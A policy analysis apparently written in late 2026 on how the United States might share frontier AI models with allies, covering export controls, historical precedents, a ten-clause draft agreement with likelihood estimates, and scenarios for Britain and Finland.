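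But these models have weaker safeguards, and an ally that relies on them swaps one foreign supplier for another. Chinese companies can choose not to publish the weights of their next models, and Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. A government could keep using weights it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated. A defence ministry may also be unwilling to use a Chinese model with secret information, even on its own machines.

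Some countries are already pursuing alternatives to American models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on the Chinese model Qwen, RUSI notes. The European Commission has proposed a package to expand computing infrastructure and open-source tools, and in Britain a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Reaching the frontier is still an ambition, since Epoch AI finds that every model there since 2023 has come from the United States. European developers such as Mistral have a more realistic role in sensitive work where a trusted supplier matters more than the best model.

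### Is a delay of months worth having?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restriction will not stop these capabilities from spreading, because smugglers get round chip controls and developers learn to do more with less computing power. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The release of Kimi K3 five weeks after the June cut-off gave this argument some support. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. The later test results suggest, however, that the analysts were less wrong than they first seemed.

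The best reply is that a restriction can be useful without being permanent. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A few months may also matter more than they used to. *On Kimi K3*, which puts that model about six months behind, remarks that "the months are denser now". Suppose we measure a model by the longest task it can finish, and this length doubles at a steady rate:

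longest task for the trailing model ÷ longest task for the leader = ½ ^ (months behind ÷ months per doubling)

A model can fall further behind the leader in ability even as its lag in months shrinks, if the length of the tasks that leading models can finish starts doubling faster. A model six months behind can finish tasks half as long as the leader's when that length doubles every six months, but only a quarter as long when it doubles every three.

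Delaying attackers' access to a stronger model is worthwhile only if defenders use the time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Anyone can run that model, so slow repairs are already dangerous. This supports keeping a stronger model from attackers for a few months, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a Finnish utility, which would use those months to make repairs.

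Chatham House also wants to keep controls. It proposes several layers, including limits on computing power, checks on who uses a model through the cloud, and limits on what those users can ask it. It says these work only if allies adopt them together, because evaders look for the country with the weakest rules. Allies could therefore offer enforcement in return for access. The United States would need that enforcement continuously, which makes it a better bargaining asset than a one-time concession.

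### Machines, sites and data

Allies' strongest material contribution is chip-making equipment. The Netherlands supplies ASML's machines, and Japan and Taiwan supply other essential parts of the chain. But leverage over chips works slowly. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, existing factories and models would keep running, whereas an American provider can close a Dutch account in an afternoon. Refusing to service installed machines would hurt sooner, but it would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States could respond by withholding the American components that ASML needs. The threat is too large for a dispute over a two-month wait. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also predicts that the allies' lead will be temporary, since Chinese companies have strong incentives to copy the technology.

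Energy and sites are more ordinary assets. OpenAI's international project includes data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A host government has legal authority over the building and its power supply, so it could ask for some of the capacity in return. Its bargaining position is weaker than Australia's at Pine Gap, because a satellite ground station has to be in the right part of the world, while a company can build its next data centre wherever it finds cheap power.

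An ally's public data, such as health records or text in a less common language, may be valuable for training. Once a developer has trained on the data, the ally cannot withdraw it in a later dispute, so the ally should agree on what it will get in return before sending anything.

### Nuclear secrets and export weapons

Two other precedents, like AI, involve capabilities rather than records. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, and in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate. But in 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about that agreement, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapons information with any country. Britain developed its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed sharing with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, and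 the two governments signed the agreement on nuclear cooperation that is still in force.

Britain helped its case for access by showing that it could manage without it, and this is the lesson usually drawn. But doing so took twelve years and an enormous national effort, and most allies never qualified. It would be harder to repeat with AI, because a national model that matched the frontier in 2026 would need replacing within a year, whereas a bomb design from 1952 remained useful for decades. The lesson about secret promises applies better to AI. Congress broke a promise to Britain partly because the promise was secret, and an ally that relies on an unpublished assurance about AI access runs the same risk.

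Arms sales are a closer match in several ways. The United States decides which allies may buy a weapon and has sometimes kept the best for itself. Congress barred exports of the F-22 fighter in the 1990s, and Japan, which had wanted it, later bought the F-35. Buyers also need American consent before passing weapons on, as Denmark and the Netherlands did before giving F-16s to Ukraine. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. The Americans found other suppliers. The comparison fails after delivery, because a buyer can keep flying a jet for some time without American help, but a customer cannot use a hosted model after the provider closes the account.

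The most instructive example of an export version is encryption software. In the 1990s, American rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies sold foreigners products with deliberately short keys. In 1995, a French researcher broke one such key in about eight days. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the weak option remained in many systems. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force ordinary browsers to use it on many websites, including the NSA's. A weaker AI model made for export might likewise leave flaws in allied software that American companies also use.

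## Likely terms of an allied access agreement

So far, allies have mostly got the same models as American customers, but later. American developers could instead sell them a deliberately weaker model, as software companies once did with encryption. In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company had promised three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then a newer version was already out. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

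An article in Chicago Policy Review predicts that such differences will become fixed tiers, with broad access to models below the frontier and selective access to frontier models. Much of the market already works this way, since in November anyone could buy Fable 5.2 while Anthropic vetted organisations for Mythos 5.2. The article also predicts that countries will get different versions of the same system. There is less evidence for this, because ENISA apparently got the same Mythos 5 as American users.

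No public agreement yet sets out this practice in terms an ally could rely on. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, promises trusted partners the "full stack" of AI technology, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the promise came without licensing terms. A first agreement would probably be a non-binding memorandum between governments, backed by contracts with developers. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments on AI at home too. In September, for example, six companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

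### A draft in ten clauses

The older pacts and current practice make the following terms the most likely in an agreement between the United States and an ally.

| Clause | Closest precedent | AI practice in late 2026 | Likely term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and tiers | Visa Waiver Program, with its conditions and regular reviews | Developers and the US government both screen organisations; the US list is secret | Washington puts countries in at least two tiers, then it and the developer vet each organisation |
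| Form of access | UKUSA's distinction between products and methods | Developers host the models and keep the weights | Hosted access only, even from a data centre on allied soil |
| What the ally gives | Police data in return for visa-free travel | Testing help and supply-chain pledges | Common security standards, action against distillation, incident data |
| Permitted uses | Limits on the use of passenger records | Vetted users in cyber defence and life sciences | Defence of government and essential services; no attacks or training of rival models; military use negotiated separately |
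| Onward sharing | Third-party rule | Developers' contracts; no public rule among governments | The US and the developer must both consent before access or unpublished results go to another country |
| Testing order and results | Originator control | Britain tests before release again, after a White House request to delay | US agencies get a short head start and a close ally joins before release; testers own their findings but need consent to share details |
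| Incident notification | Warnings among the Five Eyes cyber agencies | Developers report to American and EU authorities | The US passes on serious incidents "promptly", with a national security exception |
| Logs and review | Joint reviews of passenger records | Anthropic normally keeps Mythos data for 30 days | The developer keeps the logs; a yearly joint review can recommend changes |
| Suspension and notice | One month's notice under Britain's CLOUD Act agreement | An almost immediate cut-off in June | Immediate suspension in an emergency; one to six months' notice to end the agreement |
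| Disputes | The EU-US biometric draft, which rules out tribunals | Private talks | Consultation only |

The percentages below are rough estimates of how likely each term is to appear in an agreement if the United States and an ally publish one by the end of 2028. They are highest for terms that American officials and developers both want. If the governments keep the text secret, as the United States and Britain did with UKUSA, outsiders will have to infer the terms from who gets which models and when.

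| Clause | Confidence | Main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and tiers | 75% | Governments and developers already screen separately | Every organisation in a member country qualifies automatically |
| Form of access | 90% | Keeping the weights protects both US security and the developer's business | An allied government gets a copy of a frontier model's weights |
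| What the ally gives | 70% | Washington cannot police foreign resellers or see foreign incidents alone | The US asks only for money or investment |
| Permitted uses | 80% | Developers already restrict these uses | The same agreement gives allied armed forces general use |
| Onward sharing | 85% | Intelligence partners have long accepted a similar rule | An ally may pass on unpublished results after merely telling Washington |
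| Testing order and results | 55% | American policy changed twice in autumn 2026 | Both countries' institutes start on the same day, or allies wait until release |
| Incident notification | 65% | The US will want discretion over secret matters | A fixed deadline of 72 hours or less, with no exception |
| Logs and review | 75% | Washington has accepted advisory reviews before | Reviewers can pause sharing or order changes |
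| Suspension and notice | 85% | Officials valued speed above almost everything else in June | Washington must give notice even in an emergency |
| Disputes | 95% | The US has little reason to let outsiders judge a security decision | Either side can demand arbitration |

Negotiators will probably argue most about admission, testing, incidents and suspension.

### Who gets in, and at which level

American officials want partners who contribute to Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of it, said the United States was talking to countries with "unique capabilities", according to a Hudson Institute transcript. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that at least three members have also made funding commitments.

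Pax Silica already has a wider and a narrower group of signatories. In June, 35 countries signed its "Declaration on AI Opportunity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that only ten countries signed a November declaration on protecting sensitive technology from illicit transfer. The ten included Britain, Australia and Japan, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed, although the European Commission had joined Pax Silica on the EU's behalf in June.

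These declarations concern supply chains, so their signatories would not necessarily get access to models. But they suggest that a Gulf state with money and energy could rank above some NATO members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a hierarchy of "allies", who help build the technology, and "clients", who can only buy it.

Allies will want to know what they must do to get better access. At the G7 summit Lutnick pitched privileged access for trusted partners, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States could then grant or remove access at will while allies competed to be included. American negotiators can reply that they need discretion to exclude a country whose agencies leak. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what a country must do, such as securing its networks and policing resellers, and keep secret only the thresholds that define a dangerous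 model. Washington may still refuse, because published conditions would make it harder to reject a qualifying country for political reasons.

### Who tests first and who owns the results

Washington's reversal in October did not require developers to give Britain's AISI early access to their models. Britain will want a guaranteed number of days with each model before release. The White House will want American agencies to go first, and developers will want as few separate tests as possible.

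*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that the United States and its allies recognise one another's security evaluations. Developers would face fewer repeated tests, and allies without the necessary computing power or security-cleared staff would learn more than they could alone. The value to Britain would depend on whether recognition ran both ways. If American agencies could count AISI's results towards their own review, they would have a reason to give AISI early access. If recognition only meant that allies accepted American certificates, Britain would lose one of its best arguments for testing models itself.

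The parties will probably divide ownership of the results. AISI would own its report, the developer would control confidential details about its model, and the US government could object to releasing anything that might help an attacker. Britain should insist on one exception, the right to warn its own government and any operator in immediate danger. A warning can identify the threatened systems without explaining how to defeat the model's safeguards, so the exception would do the developer fairly little harm.

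### When an ally hears of an incident

The US government is starting to collect the reports that allies want. On 9 October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In November the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). But the US law on cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December, so Washington might be promising allies reports that companies had become less willing to provide.

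Britain will also have reports to offer. A cyber security bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). These reports would be useful to the United States because an attacker who misuses an American model against a British target may try the same method on an American one.

Negotiators will argue over how quickly Washington must pass on warnings. In the earlier example of a stolen password in Melbourne, the incident was discovered on 1 March, and Australia would have heard about it through official channels on 30 March. If the developer had also told Washington by 4 March, and an agreement gave Washington 72 hours to pass on the warning, Australia would have known by 7 March. American officials will probably resist a fixed deadline, since they may want to repair their own systems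 first, as they did with the cryptographic weaknesses. They might accept a deadline for a short alert if they could send the technical details later.

### How quickly access can end

In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Notice is worth most to a customer that needs time to switch to another model:

loss from a cut-off = daily loss × (days needed to switch − days of notice)

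The loss is zero if the notice is at least as long as the switch takes. Suppose a power company needs 30 days to move its security monitoring to another model and loses one unit of protection for each day between losing access and completing the move. With 90 minutes' notice it loses about 30 units, with two weeks' notice it loses 16, and with 30 days or more it loses none. Keeping a tested alternative that it could switch to in 15 days would help the company as much as 15 days' notice.

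Giving notice is risky for the provider because it can help attackers. If someone has just found a way around a model's safeguards, a month's notice gives others a month to use it. The United States will therefore almost certainly keep an emergency power like the one it used in June.

An agreement could still limit how officials use that power. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would check a claimed threat within 72 hours, impose a temporary, proportionate remedy if the threat was real, and explain its decision in writing within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require a repair and closer monitoring, while a more serious one could justify restricting access. Any restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

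If these rules had applied on 12 June, the agency would have had to judge Amazon's jailbreak by 15 June. It could have taken until mid-July to explain its decision, longer than the actual ban lasted. The main benefit would therefore have been a narrower restriction, under which Anthropic could probably have repaired the model while most customers kept using it. A court would also have had a written decision to review.

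Some American experts would support such limits. Within a week of the June restrictions, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber specialists signed an open letter against them, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A promise from the State Department alone would still be weak, because Commerce issued the June order without interagency review. Commerce itself would have to accept the limits, preferably in its published rules.

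### Britain under the draft

Suppose Britain signs this agreement and a developer has a near-final model on 1 March 2027, six weeks before its planned launch on 12 April. American agencies get a two-week head start, so AISI begins on 15 March and has 28 days before the launch. If AISI had to wait for a full 30-day American review, it would have 12 days.

On 29 March AISI finds a reliable way around the safeguards. It tells the developer and CAISI at once, and warns the British government in general terms. The developer has two weeks to fix the model before launch. Canada then asks for the details, and AISI must get consent from both Washington and the developer before replying.

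That rule would limit one of Britain's plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. AISI could still teach them its methods and share its published software, but it could not freely pass on what it had learned from an unreleased American model. Britain would do well to negotiate standing consent for a few partners before making them specific promises.

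When the model launches, British banks and hospitals with strong enough security could apply for access alongside American ones. In return, Britain would provide testing staff, incident reports and enforcement against resellers. The November Budget put another £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defences and protection for public services, so Britain could probably meet these commitments.

In May the United States suspends the model because of a serious jailbreak. AISI loses access within hours, along with everyone else in Britain. It keeps its findings and can advise British users on what to repair, but it cannot test the corrected version until the United States allows it. The agreement would give Britain valuable priority in testing but very little protection against an emergency cut-off. Britain might get better terms informally, since American officials who rely on AISI's tests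 would have a reason to restore its access first.

### Finland under the draft

Finland has no testing institute like AISI, but it would have a vote on an EU-wide agreement. In most fields, EU governments can approve such an agreement with the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, provided those states have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Finland has just over 1 percent, so it could not block the agreement alone. It would have a veto only if the subject required unanimity, as foreign and security policy usually does.

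Suppose the EU enters the second tier and waits three months for each of the strongest models, as ENISA did for Mythos 5. A Finnish power company would get the April model on 12 July 2027. If attackers needed 6 to 12 months to get something similar, the wait would use up a quarter to half of the company's time to prepare.

The company would also need approval from several bodies. Finland might nominate it as an essential service, the developer would check its security, and the US government could object. ENISA's access would not automatically extend to the company.

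Finland would receive test results through the European Commission, probably as a summary. If it wanted AISI to explain them, the onward-sharing clause would again require consent from the US government and the developer. Incident reports could arrive faster, because the AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with national authorities.

Suspension is a particular risk for a small member of a large group. If a reseller in another EU country supplied a Chinese laboratory with a US model's answers for distillation (training another model on them), Washington might suspend access for the whole EU. Finland should therefore ask for a clause requiring Washington to act first against the reseller, then against the country that failed to control it. American negotiators could accept this if they trusted each member state to enforce the rules, but a company can open an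 account in one EU country and operate from another, which makes national enforcement harder.

Finland would have the most influence while governments were drafting the negotiating mandate. It could ask then that any better terms Washington gave one member state apply to all of them. That would matter because Chicago Policy Review expects only a "narrower set of European states" to negotiate as close allies, and Finland may not be among them. France and Germany might oppose equal treatment if they thought they could do better alone. Even without equal treatment, Finland would probably gain by voting for the agreement, because on its own it has much less to offer Washington than the whole EU market does. However, negotiating together in the biometric talks gave EU states common safeguards without ending American pressure on each of them.

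### What published proposals would change

Chicago Policy Review's own proposal gives allies much the same duties as the draft. They would adopt common security standards, report incidents, check end users and limit onward transfer. In exchange, Washington would explain what determines each ally's level of access, when it can restrict that access, and how it will protect allies from abrupt withdrawal. The United States can insist on the duties, so they are more likely to survive negotiation than its assurances to allies.

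RUSI wants shared standards for who gets access and when, with published criteria and a way to challenge decisions. It argues that developers would benefit too, because each now faces government pressure alone and a common standard would make that pressure easier to resist. Developers could therefore be partners for allies in the negotiations. However, they may hesitate to use the standard to resist pressure, since a place on Washington's trusted list can also bring government contracts.

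Through Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, Burnham wants G20 countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, that developers should report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should serve the public. AISI is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Compact could strengthen an access agreement's clauses on testing and incidents, but the government's announcement contains nothing about which countries may use a model. China and Russia belong to the G20, so privileged access for American allies would be difficult to negotiate there.

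Other proposals would have allies work on the terms directly. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia cannot afford to build frontier models and should concentrate on influencing how the United States shares them. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a British and Canadian partnership on deploying AI that European and Asian allies could join later. Such a group could agree on security checks in advance and offer Washington one system to inspect.

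Several proposals would make allies less dependent on any agreement. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining domestic models below the frontier with several deals to import the best models. ORF Middle East says middle powers should plan for exit and make their systems work with more than one supplier. Both approaches would let a customer switch suppliers faster. But contracts with several American developers protect an ally only against a decision by one company, because the Commerce Department could send the same order to all of them.

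A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) goes further and proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. If they succeeded, they would have a much better fallback. But they would still need advanced chips, and Brookings points out that American export rules apply to some semiconductor equipment made abroad. A joint project might therefore need Washington's cooperation for years before it gave its members much independence.

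A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells one of the alternatives, but the draft also suggests combining the two. An ally has good reason to accept hosted access for the most demanding work and keep its own models for services that must not stop.

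### Where the two sides could trade

Allies will ask for notice, continuity and joint review. The United States and its developers will ask for strong security, checks on customers and a quick way to cut off their access. Some of these requests are more compatible than they seem.

| Request | Why the other side may resist | Possible trade |
|---|---|---|
| Ally wants notice | Attackers could use the time | Notice for ordinary changes; written reasons soon after an emergency cut |
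| Ally wants guaranteed continuity | The developer would have to reserve computing capacity | The previous model stays available when Washington suspends the newest |
| Ally wants joint review | Reviews could expose secrets | Security-cleared allied officials see audit reports |
| Provider wants strict security standards | Small hospitals and utilities may not be able to afford them | The ally pays for shared, secure systems |
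| Provider wants customer checks | Users lose some privacy | The ally verifies organisations and sends the developer only the result |
| Provider wants quick revocation | Users may lose a service they depend on | The developer closes the offending account before cutting off a country |

Washington could realistically promise allies continued access to an older model during a ban on a newer one, since even the June ban left Anthropic's other models running. An ally's hospitals would have weaker protection for a few weeks, but they would not have to rebuild their defences around a different supplier. The promise would need an exception for cases where the older model had the same flaw.

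Joint review may become easier as developers hire outside auditors. On 3 December the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire them by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the auditors examine how developers handle access and incidents, allied officials could read the auditors' findings without searching customers' logs. However, the accord is not binding, and allies would need a right to see the reports.

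American officials say their caution also protects allies. In June, Helberg said a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models helped keep friends and partners from being attacked (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). An ally that shares this concern could offer to verify more customers itself. Anthropic had to shut out everyone in June partly because it could not tell who was using its models. If allied governments had already verified their hospitals, utilities and banks, officials could have blocked a suspicious group and left those organisations connected. Customer checks are usually a concession to the provider, but here they would also give allies a practical argument for narrower cut-offs.
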